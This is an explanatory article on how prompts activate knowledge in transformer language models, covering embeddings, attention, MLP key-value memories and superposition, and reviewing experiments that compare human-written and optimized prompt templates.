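# How prompts activate knowledge in language models: embedding similarity and internal mechanisms

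## From tokens to answers: embeddings, hidden states and weights

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, its weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The same weights produce the name of a capital city after one prompt and a line of code after another. The prompt must therefore determine which of the facts and habits learned in training affect the output.

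A popular explanation of this selection is that a prompt brings out a piece of knowledge because the prompt's embedding lies close to the region where the model stores that knowledge. An embedding is a vector that the model makes from text, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Whether the explanation is true depends on which vector "embedding" refers to and on what "close" measures, and there are several candidates for each. They are easiest to tell apart by following one short prompt, "The capital of France is", through a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the formulas for the usual kind of transformer, which produces text one piece at a time.

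### From text to vectors

The model's tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that each of the five words here is one token. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, but the number has no meaning of its own. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, nothing about the numbers 5847 and 8392 would reveal that they stand for "cat" and "dog". The model uses the number only to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's input embedding. In RoBERTa-base, a small transformer examined in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025), the table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers each. Some models add a second vector to the embedding to encode the token's position in the text, while others encode position later, during the attention step.

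At this stage, no token has influenced another. The word "France" gets the same row in "The capital of France is" as in a sentence about the novelist Anatole France. The model computes its answer from the final "is", which starts from the same vector in this prompt as in "The capital of Japan is". The information that makes the two answers differ must therefore reach that position later.

### The residual stream and attention

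A transformer consists of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every token position by addition. Write x for the vector at one position before a layer. The layer computes

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

and passes x_new to the next layer. (Before each step the model also rescales the vector, which the formulas leave out.) The vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that position and layer. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer it equals the input embedding plus every update that any layer has added, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that it is the only channel between components at different layers and positions.

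Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies each hidden state by three fixed matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "is", the head takes the inner product of that position's query with the key at each position up to and including its own. (An inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.) It divides these scores by a constant and uses the softmax function to convert them into positive shares that sum to 1. The shares might be 0.8 for "France" and 0.05 for each of the other four tokens. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the sum by a fourth fixed matrix. It adds the result, which carries information about France, to the residual stream at "is", where the model predicts the next token.

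The shares are often called "attention weights", which can be confusing because the model computes them anew for every prompt. Only the matrices are weights in the sense of fixed parameters. Heads cannot use later positions, so the hidden state at "France" depends on "The capital of" but not on "is".

### The MLP layer as keys and values

After attention comes the MLP layer, which treats each position separately. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, write it in two steps:

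u = f(xK^T + b_K)

output = uV + b_V

Here x is the hidden state that enters the MLP layer, with d numbers. K and V are weight matrices with d_m rows of d numbers each, and d_m is typically four times d. The vectors b_K and b_V are learned constants (biases), and f is a simple function applied to each number separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The i-th entry of u is f(x·k_i + b_i), where k_i is the i-th row of K and b_i is the i-th entry of b_K. The output is b_V plus the sum of the rows v_i of V, each multiplied by u_i. A neuron consists of a key vector k_i, a value vector v_i and the number u_i, which depends on the input.

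Consider an example with two neurons and two dimensions. Let x = (2, 1), with keys k_1 = (1, 1) and k_2 = (1, −3), and biases −1 and 0. For the first neuron, the dot product plus the bias is 3 − 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For the second, it is −1 + 0 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. If v_1 = (0.5, 3) and b_V is zero, the MLP layer adds 2 × (0.5, 3) = (1, 6) to the residual stream, and v_2 has no effect because it is multiplied by 0.

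*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) made this the standard way to think about stored knowledge. It proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that the matching value raises the scores of the tokens likely to come next. In the running example, an idealised neuron would have a key whose inner product with the hidden state is large when that state carries both "France" and "capital", and a value that raises the score of "Paris". Geva and colleagues credit Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2019) with an earlier observation of the formal resemblance, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Geva and colleagues added the question of what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

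An MLP layer is a looser kind of memory than a database that returns one record, because any number of its neurons can fire at once and their values add up. In older designs known as neural memories, a softmax forces the coefficients to sum to 1, so a larger coefficient for one entry leaves less for the others. An MLP layer has no such constraint. Researchers also disagree about what should count as a key. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a per-neuron view, in which every row of K is a key, from a per-layer view, in which the whole vector u is the key and V maps it to a value. On the per-layer view, there are infinitely many possible keys, and a fact can correspond to a pattern across thousands of neurons rather than to any single neuron.

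Beckmann (2026) notes in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that one can read any product of a vector and a matrix in two equivalent ways. One can see each column of the matrix as combining many input features into one output feature, or each row as stored content that an input feature retrieves, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Beckmann finds the second reading natural when a model writes a biography of Michael Jordan from a prompt with little besides his name, since the biographical content has to come from the weights. But the algebra fits both readings equally well, and even an MLP layer filled with random numbers would have "keys" and "values", so only experiments on trained models can show that a particular key-value pair holds a particular fact.

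### Next-token probabilities

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "a", their probabilities would be about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The model or its user picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

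The final hidden state is a sum and the unembedding step is a matrix product, so one can also split a logit into contributions from each component (leaving aside the rescaling before the last step). Part of the score for "Paris" comes directly from the input embedding of "is", part from each attention head and part from each MLP layer. "The model knows that Paris is the capital" is shorthand for a total that many components may have contributed to.

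### Four vectors with one name

People use "embedding" for two kinds of vector in the forward pass. The input embedding is a fixed row in a table, while the hidden state is computed and depends on the text before it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with the word "bank". A static table has one vector for the word, whether the sentence is about withdrawing money or about a swimmer on a river bank, while a transformer computes different vectors for the two uses. In a model that uses only earlier context, a clue can affect the hidden state at "bank" only if it comes before the word. "River" can do so in "the river bank", but in "go to the bank to withdraw some money", the phrase "to withdraw some money" can affect only the states of tokens after "bank".

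Search engines and similar tools use a different kind of vector, the sentence embedding, which represents a whole text and usually comes from a separate model. According to *StaRSE* (2026), Sentence-BERT adapted transformers to produce these embeddings. Developers train such models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the vectors for "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the French capital" should be close. These vectors are convenient for comparing prompts, but the language model that answers the prompt never receives them. A high similarity score therefore reflects how another network represents the two texts.

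A language model's last hidden state can mislead when used as a sentence embedding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Embeddings* that training pushes this state towards predicting the next token rather than summarising the text. In their example, a sentence about a merger has the chief executive say that the deal was done, and a sentence about an operation has the surgeon say that the procedure was done. Just before "done", the two hidden states may be close because both are used to predict the same word, although the sentences have little else in common.

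The remaining sense comes from prompt tuning, in which developers freeze all of a model's weights, put a few extra vectors in front of the prompt's input embeddings, and adjust those vectors by gradient descent until the model performs some task. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) calls the sequence of trained vectors a soft prompt. These vectors have the same width as the input embeddings and enter the model at the same place, but they don't come from a table lookup. Each token of ordinary text can only take one of the vectors in the embedding table, whereas a soft-prompt vector can lie anywhere in the input space. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) notes that this includes regions that no wording reaches. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) warns against inferring a vector's function from the token nearest to it. A vector can move far from the token it started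 at and still be closer to that token than to any other.

### How fixed weights can be active or inactive

When researchers say that a prompt "activates" some of a model's weights, they mean that those weights affect the output on that input and the others do not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a weight can have no effect. The direction it reads from may be perpendicular to the incoming hidden state, so their inner product is zero. Or the weight may feed a ReLU neuron whose input is negative, so the neuron outputs zero and the weight has no effect on later computation.

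Suppose a weight vector reads along (0, 1, 0). Its inner product with the hidden state x = (3, 0, 4) is 0, so it contributes nothing, but the same weight vector gives 2 when x = (3, 2, 4). *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies this idea to whole matrices. It approximates a weight matrix by a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u. A piece that takes part in the computation adds (v·x)u, so its effect grows with the component of x along v. Bushnaq and colleagues call such pieces parameter subcomponents.

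In practice, whether a weight or neuron is active is mostly a matter of degree. Real hidden states are rarely exactly perpendicular to a weight vector. Many models use smoother functions than ReLU, which give a small number instead of exactly zero for negative inputs. A neuron with a positive bias also fires when its key is perpendicular to the hidden state, though its output then comes from the bias, not the prompt. Any count of "active" weights or neurons therefore depends on a chosen threshold.

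### Comparing and changing hidden states

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of closeness between two vectors. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. An MLP layer uses the inner product without this division, so a longer hidden state can activate a neuron more strongly at the same angle. A high cosine can also come from a component that all the vectors share. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 even though their second coordinates are opposite. If every vector in a collection has a first coordinate near 10, the information that distinguishes them is in the second coordinate, which barely affects the cosine. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) raises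 this concern about hidden states.

A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In three dimensions, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the horizontal plane, and the projection of (3, 4, 5) onto that plane is (3, 4, 0). When the vectors are hidden states, researchers call this an activation subspace. They ask, for example, whether a handful of directions out of several thousand encode which country a prompt names.

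Superposition makes that harder to answer. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for networks that exploit this to represent more features than they have dimensions. In its opening example, five features share two dimensions and, when each feature is rarely present, point to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions there have a cosine of 0.31, so when one feature is active, its neighbours also appear weakly active. With many dimensions the overlap can be far smaller, and it does little harm if few features are active at once. Superposition also means that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This complicates the key-value reading but does not refute it, because, as Beckmann points out, weights can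 still link one direction to another when neither coincides with a neuron.

To find out whether hidden states contain certain information, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state x and computes w·x + b with a learned direction w. For example, one could train a probe on hidden states from prompts about many countries to give a positive number when the country is in Europe. If it succeeds on countries absent from its training data, the hidden states contain that information in a form that a single direction can pick out. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is a correlation; the model may not use that direction when it answers.

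Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. One runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the hidden state at "Italy" after some layer. Then one runs it on "The capital of France is", overwrites the hidden state at "France" after the same layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the top answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the saved state carried information that the later layers used. A finer version swaps only the component along one direction. For example, with the direction (1, 0), patching from (7, 1) into (3, 4) gives (7, 4). An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because attention heads in earlier layers may already have copied the information to "is". Ferrando and colleagues add that later components sometimes compensate for a change, and that replacing a state with zeros or noise can put the model in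 conditions that no real text would produce.

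## Three versions of the claim that prompts work by similarity

*How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (François Chollet, 2023) states the popular explanation unusually clearly. It compares a language model to a database that holds both facts and "vector programs", which are functions that map points in the embedding space to other points. In this analogy, a prompt is a search query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction picks out a program, and the poem and the name "Shakespeare" are its inputs. Rewording the instruction as "Lyrically rephrase this text" would point to "a very similar location in program space", so the model would run a program that behaves almost the same way.

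Chollet bases this on word2vec, a 2013 system that learned one vector per word and gave words that often occur together a high cosine similarity. He argues that transformers do something similar at every layer, because attention gives more weight to tokens whose vectors already have a high inner product and so draws those vectors closer together. He warns that the database is "only a mental model". This mental model supports the sensible advice to try several wordings, since neighbouring programs may differ in quality. It is incomplete as an account of the mechanism because it doesn't specify which vector points into the database or what is stored at that location.

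### What a cluster of knowledge could be

A "cluster" of knowledge could be a set of nearby vectors, a set of neurons that fire together, or a set of weights that the model uses together. Researchers have found structures of each kind, but they don't always coincide.

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, report that prompts on the same topic produce clusters of nearby vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" produce almost the same hidden state at layer 24, although the two questions share few words. Prompts about programming languages also form clusters, at layer 19. When they averaged the hidden states of prompts about Harry Potter and multiplied the average by the unembedding matrix, the top tokens included "Hogwarts", "wizard" and even "£". The shared location therefore carries information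 about the topic. But the two Tolkien questions have different answers, one about a wizard and the other about a volcano, so the information that distinguishes them must lie in the small difference between the two states, or in the states at other positions and layers.

There is also evidence that regions affect the computation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated hidden states away from their original directions and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up a few layers later. In some regions, which they call basins, the layers squeeze neighbouring points together, so a small disturbance has little effect. Pairs of hidden states from real text usually lay in separate basins with a zone of stretching between them, whereas artificial states with matching statistics tended to share a basin. In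 Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin. Moving states from English Wikipedia text into the Chinese basin made a Chinese token the most likely next one in 69% of 10,000 cases. A shift of one fixed length, tuned beforehand, did so in 68%, so knowing the basin's location added little on this text, though it added about three percentage points on text from other websites. The experiment is good evidence for regions that govern the output's language, a much broader property than a particular fact.

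The results for neurons that fire together depend on how researchers group them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, estimated which neurons mattered most for each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered together. They then removed groups to see whether the predictions changed. After "an", one group of six neurons raises the scores of words that begin with a vowel. Others copy a name from earlier in the text, close a bracket or multiply numbers. At least one group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. These groups look more like operations than topics. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes groups in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that resemble topics, such as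 programming, mathematics and science, but it labels them from summaries of the texts where they were most active. A neuron can be active throughout a text about mathematics without influencing the next word much.

Clusters of weights might consist of the parameter subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. Subcomponents that many inputs use together would form a cluster, even if no single neuron belonged to it.

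At a coarse scale, some of these senses agree. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Directions that were active in the same stretches of text also tended to be close in angle, far more than chance would produce. The clearest division separated code and mathematics from English prose.

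A region of hidden states that produce similar outputs can contain many different patterns of active neurons. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved a hidden state in Qwen2-0.5B from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output typically stayed almost constant, jumped once, and then stayed almost constant again, as if the state had crossed a single border between two regions. Each neuron in this kind of model has a gate, an inner product that largely determines whether the neuron is active. Over the same path, the gates of hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer changed sign.

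### The three claims

The popular idea divides into three claims, which differ in the vectors they compare.

The input-similarity claim is that prompts select knowledge by how close their input embeddings are to that knowledge or to each other. Input embeddings are the fixed rows of the embedding table, before any layer has processed them. This is the most literal reading of the idea that a prompt's embedding lies near some knowledge.

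The hidden-state-similarity claim is that prompts that produce similar hidden states at some layer produce similar behaviour. Chytas and Singh's account of attractors is one version of this claim. One can also compare hidden states only within a subspace, such as the directions that encode a topic. Several subspaces may then have competing effects on the model's response to one prompt.

The key-matching claim is that a model selects stored associations through inner products between hidden states and learned weight vectors. Selection depends only on how far each hidden state points along particular learned directions, so the claim doesn't require whole prompts to resemble each other.

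### What the architecture guarantees

The key-matching claim is partly true by construction, because the inner product of a hidden state with a neuron's key helps determine how much that neuron contributes. Whether a trained model's keys correspond to anything recognisable remains an open question.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that had the highest inner product with each key. Graduate students found at least one repeated pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as beginnings that end in the same word. Topics became more common in layers 10 to 16, and one key in the last layer responded to text about television programmes. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token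 that followed the key's highest-scoring sentence beginning in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%.

A typical input matched many memories at once, activating between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. The experiment supports the view that keys detect patterns, although the 25 strongest examples for a neuron may show a clearer pattern than its usual activity would.

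Attention also uses inner products, between queries and keys. Both come from hidden states multiplied by learned matrices, so one can write the score between positions i and j as

score = x_i M x_j^T

where M is the query matrix times the transpose of the key matrix. If M were the identity matrix, the score would be the plain inner product of the two hidden states. A trained M can be very different. Take a two-dimensional M with a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then x = (1, 0) gives a score of 1 to the perpendicular vector (0, 1) and a score of 0 to a copy of itself. Reversing the roles of the two vectors also gives 0.

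This matters because the relations a model needs are often one-way. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example of "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river". A symmetric measure can record that the words occur together, but not which one flooded the other. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) computed M for many trained models. M was more symmetric in models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Models that predict the next word, including GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, had less symmetric matrices in which a few columns were much larger than the rest. Similarity therefore describes attention in BERT better than it does in the models behind chatbots.

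None of this implies the input-similarity claim. MLP keys are compared with hidden states, which already contain information that attention has moved from other positions. The two flooding sentences describe different events but contain exactly the same words, so if each word is one token, their average input embeddings are identical, with a cosine of 1.

The hidden-state-similarity claim is true in an extreme case. A transformer's operations are continuous, so if two prompts of the same length produced hidden states that were close enough at every position after some layer, their outputs would also be close. But the architecture alone doesn't determine how close the hidden states must be. A cosine similarity of 0.9 may be enough in one model but not in another, because it depends on which directions the later weights are sensitive to.

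### Similar vectors, different neurons

Two hidden states can have a high cosine similarity and still activate entirely different neurons, as a small example shows. The example uses three hidden states, A = (3, 1, 0), B = (3, 0, 1) and C = (0, 1, 0), and an MLP layer with two neurons. The neurons' keys are k_1 = (0, 1, −1) and k_2 = (0, −1, 1), their biases are zero, and the activation function f is ReLU.

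The inner product of A and B is 9, and each has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10, or 0.9. The inner product of A and C is 1, and C has length 1, so their cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

| Hidden state | Cosine with A | Inner product with k_1 | Inner product with k_2 | Neuron outputs after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| B = (3, 0, 1) | 0.9 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
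| C = (0, 1, 0) | 0.32 | 1 | −1 | (1, 0) |

A and B have no active neuron in common. If the value of the first neuron raises the score of "Paris" and the value of the second raises the score of "Rome", the layer pushes these two similar states towards different answers. It adds the same vector to A and C, although they point in very different directions.

The large first coordinate accounts for most of the cosine between A and B, but both keys have a zero there, so it doesn't affect their dot products with the two states. The difference A − B is (0, 1, −1), which equals k_1, so k_1 points in the direction in which the two states differ. The first coordinate could represent "this is a question about a European capital" and the others the country.

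With other keys, similarity would predict the layer's output better. The key (1, 0, 0), for example, has an inner product of 3 with both A and B, and 0 with C. Real layers contain thousands of keys, some of which may respond to features two prompts share and others to features that differ. The example also covers only what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream, which still contains A or C itself, so a later layer can respond to the difference between them.

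### Attention as an associative memory

The strongest theoretical case for similarity comes from Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. A Hopfield network is a memory that stores vectors and retrieves a complete one from a noisy or partial version. Ramsauer and colleagues proposed a form of it with the update rule

new state = X softmax(βX^T q)

where the columns of X are the stored vectors, q is the query and β is a positive number that controls how sharply the rule favours the best match. Suppose that the memory contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) and that the query is (0.8, 0.3). With β = 10, the scores are 8 and 3, softmax turns them into shares of 0.993 and 0.007, and the result is almost exactly (1, 0). With β = 1 the shares are 0.62 and 0.38, so the result is a blend.

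Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random vectors such a memory can store grows exponentially with their dimension. Retrieval usually takes a single step if the stored vector is well separated from the others. A vector's separation is its inner product with itself minus its largest inner product with any other stored vector, and the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as this separation grows.

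The update rule has the same form as attention. The query is one hidden state multiplied by the query matrix, the stored vectors are hidden states multiplied by the key matrix, and β is one over the square root of the key dimension. Attention then applies the value matrix to the result. In a language model, all of these hidden states come from the current prompt. At the last position of "The capital of France is", the memory contains five entries, one for each token. None of them contains information about "Paris" unless an earlier layer has added it. The theorems therefore concern retrieval from the current text and do not show that a prompt lies close to knowledge from training.

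Even within the text, an attention head does not usually retrieve one entry cleanly. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens made up 90% of each head's attention in BERT. Most heads averaged over several tokens, and many in the lower layers spread that 90% over more than half of the sequence. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) distinguishes the capacity to store items from the capacity to address them, which means picking out the right related token in any context. To answer the question about France, a head at "is" has to find "France", even though the two words have little in common.

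Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, extend the comparison to MLP layers. They describe attention as a short-term memory that the model discards after answering, and an MLP layer as a long-term memory filled during training. The surname of a character introduced in the prompt would come from attention, and a celebrity's surname from an MLP layer. They also calculate that MLP layers retrieve less precisely. When a query equals one of N random stored keys with d dimensions, an MLP layer with ReLU has a noise-to-signal ratio of about N/(2d). With four times as many neurons as dimensions, the ratio would be 2, so the unwanted entries would outweigh the wanted one. Their formula for attention gives a ratio below 0.001 for 1,000 tokens and 64-dimensional keys. Trained keys are not random, but the calculation may explain why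 MLP layers return mixtures of entries, as Geva and colleagues observed.

A different derivation comes closer to comparing a prompt with knowledge from training. Each step of plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding products of an error vector e_t and the input x_t that the layer received at that moment. As *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* points out, one can therefore write a trained linear layer in terms of its training data:

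Wx = W_0 x + Σ_t e_t (x_t·x)

Here W_0 is the matrix before training, and e_t includes the step size. The layer's response to a new hidden state x depends on the inner products of x with hidden states from training, so in this sense similarity to past inputs matters. But the sum runs over all the training data, its terms can cancel, and the past inputs are hidden states rather than prompts or input embeddings. The formula is also not exact for the usual training methods, which rescale the update to each weight separately.

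### What each claim predicts

These claims can be tested by changing a prompt's wording and meaning separately. For example, "The capital of France is" can be paraphrased as "The French government has its seat in the city of". Replacing "France" with "Japan" changes only one word, but it also changes the answer. Other useful comparisons are a French translation and a meaningless string, which a computer search can find, that still makes the model answer "Paris".

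The model computes the inner products for every prompt, so no output could refute the weakest form of the key-matching claim. The predictions below therefore add the assumption that the model uses largely the same keys each time it produces a given fact. That may not hold if the model stores a fact in several places, since two wordings could then produce "Paris" through different neurons.

| Test | Input-similarity claim | Hidden-state-similarity claim | Key-matching claim |
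|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The answer stays the same only if the tokens of the two wordings have nearby input embeddings | Hidden states converge at some layer before the answer | Both wordings activate the keys for the fact, even if the rest of their hidden states differ |
| One-word change that alters the question | The answer changes little, because nearly all the input embeddings are the same | Hidden states separate at some layer, and by more than those of paraphrases | Different keys become active, possibly with little change in cosine |
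| Meaningless but effective prompt | Its input embeddings lie near those of an ordinary prompt for the same answer | Its input embeddings may be far away, but later hidden states approach those of the ordinary prompt | It activates the keys for the fact and may otherwise look quite different |
| Same question in another language | The answer carries over only if translated words have nearby input embeddings | Hidden states converge at some layer, at least in directions that do not encode language | The keys for the fact are the same, while others set the output language |

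The one-word change is the hardest test for the input-similarity claim, because the "France" and "Japan" prompts share four of their five tokens but need different answers, while a paraphrase that needs the same answer may share hardly any. The claim can hold only if the similarity measure gives the right word far more weight than the others, and finding that word already requires some processing of the context. In one pair that Janiak and colleagues tested, changing "And then she picked up the phone to call her" to "call him" changed the most likely next token from "mom" to a full stop. The output changed abruptly as the hidden state moved from one version to the other.

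The same study also shows that the hidden-state-similarity claim can pass a test merely because the prompts end in the same token. Among randomly chosen pairs of prompts, those with no sharp jump consistently shared their final token, even when they came from unrelated sentences. Janiak and colleagues intervened after the first layer, where the last word still dominates the hidden state. A fair test needs paraphrases with different endings and altered questions with the same ending, like the prompts about France and Japan.

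Translation can separate the hidden-state-similarity claim from the key-matching claim. Finlayson and colleagues' basins show that hidden states in the middle layers still differ by language. But a question and its translation could activate the same keys if the activation of those keys does not depend on the directions that encode language, just as the activation of k_1 and k_2 does not depend on the first coordinate in the example above. The amount of overlap found may depend on how it is measured. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) compared a model's sparse-autoencoder features on spatial reasoning problems in different languages. It found some shared features when it compared how often each feature was active, but substantially less overlap when it compared how much each feature contributed to the answer.

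## Does closeness between prompts predict the model's answers?

If prompts select knowledge by closeness, a model should give the same answer to two prompts more often when the prompts are closer. Kervadec and colleagues tested this in 2023 by taking many prompts that ask for the same fact, measuring how close each pair was, and counting matching answers. Theirs is still the most direct test of the input-similarity claim. They found that closeness predicts agreement fairly well between two human-written prompts, but hardly at all between a human-written prompt and one found by computer search.

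### Human, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt templates

The experiment used OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two small open models from 2022, and facts from the LAMA dataset. Each fact is a triple, such as Lavoisier Island, "continent" and Antarctica. A template turns the first item into a prompt, and the model is right if it gives the third item the highest probability.

The human templates for a relation are near-paraphrases of one another, such as "X belongs to the continent of Y", where X is the subject and Y marks where the model answers. AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) builds templates by searching the model's vocabulary, using gradients to estimate which token changes would make the correct answers more likely. For OPT-1.3b and the continent relation, it produced "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y". OptiPrompt uses prompt tuning to train five vectors in place of tokens. Kervadec and colleagues ran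 both methods ten times per relation from different random starting points. They kept the relations for which at least one template of every kind had an accuracy above 10%, which left 24 for OPT-1.3b.

OPT-1.3b answered more accurately with machine-optimized prompts than with human templates. It was correct 28.8% of the time with human templates, 46.1% with AutoPrompt and 58.0% with OptiPrompt. AutoPrompt did better than the human templates even though its prompts looked nothing like the model's training text. Their average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, was about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human templates.

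AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both learn from up to 1,000 triples per relation, so the trained prompts could themselves contain information about the answers. Kervadec and colleagues also ran these prompts on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The AutoPrompt templates scored 0% on nearly every relation, and the OptiPrompt vectors could at best make the model repeat the relation's most common answer. The high scores therefore require a trained model, but some of OptiPrompt's lead may come from having learned which answers are common.

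### Three measurements for each pair

For every pair of templates for the same relation, Kervadec and colleagues computed input similarity, output agreement and neuron overlap. Input similarity is the cosine similarity of the templates' input embeddings. Output agreement is the share of test cases in which both templates lead to the same answer. Neuron overlap is the number of MLP neurons active for both templates, divided by the number active for at least one of them. A neuron counts as active for a template if its value is above zero for more than 20% of the relation's subjects. If one template activates neurons 1 to 4 and the other activates neurons 3 to 6, they share two neurons out of six, an overlap of 33 on a scale from 0 to 100.

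They then calculated how strongly each measure correlates with the others across pairs. These are the results for OPT-1.3b:

| Templates in the pair | Input similarity with output agreement | Neuron overlap with output agreement | Input similarity with neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AutoPrompt and AutoPrompt | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| OptiPrompt and OptiPrompt | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
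| Human and AutoPrompt | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Human and OptiPrompt | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Input similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in agreement among human templates, but only about 3% between human and AutoPrompt templates. Between human and OptiPrompt templates, the correlation of similarity with agreement is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.08). OPT-350m showed the same contrast, with correlations of 0.53 among human templates, 0.11 between human and AutoPrompt templates, and 0.14 between human and OptiPrompt templates.

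The average neuron overlap also depended on the kind of template. Across both models, it ranged from 33% to 66% for two templates of the same kind and from 13% to 26% for templates of different kinds. The lower range may be little higher than chance would produce. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of all neurons have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 11% if each template activates 20% of the neurons and 18% if each activates 30%.

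The differences extended through all the model's layers. A linear classifier could identify the kind of template from the neuron activations in any single layer, even on relations absent from its training data. Kervadec and colleagues also picked out neurons that were typical of one kind of template and mattered to the output, then found which words in Wikipedia activated them most. The neurons typical of human templates responded mostly to ordinary words, while those typical of OptiPrompt responded to runs of punctuation, fragments of code and non-Latin characters. It is still unexplained why the OptiPrompt neurons should help a model name a continent, but Kervadec and colleagues conjecture that they nudge it towards the right answers through connections that arose by chance in training.

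### Why the rule holds only within one kind of prompt

Two human templates for the same relation tend to share words, grammar and word order. If one is a small rewording of the other, the model will perform mostly the same computation on both and give many of the same answers. A high cosine between two such prompts reflects many specific features they share. An AutoPrompt string has none of the grammar of a human template, so a slightly higher cosine between the two may reflect one shared word that the model didn't need for its answer.

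For closeness between prompts to predict answers as a general rule, it would have to mean the same thing wherever the prompts came from. Input similarity was lower between the kinds of prompt than within them, and differences in similarity were a poor predictor of the answers. If the knowledge sat in one region of the input space, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt should have produced prompts closer to that region, and the templates nearest to a good human template should have behaved most like it, but neither happened. This is strong evidence against the claim that input similarity explains how knowledge is selected, though similarity can still be a rough guide when comparing two ordinary paraphrases.

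The neuron results also count against a simple version of the key-matching claim, in which the same set of neurons fires whenever the model produces a given fact. But the overlap covers all the active neurons in the network, and most of them may have nothing to do with the fact. Two templates could share the few neurons that supply "Antarctica" and still have a low overlap. Checking this requires neuron attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer.

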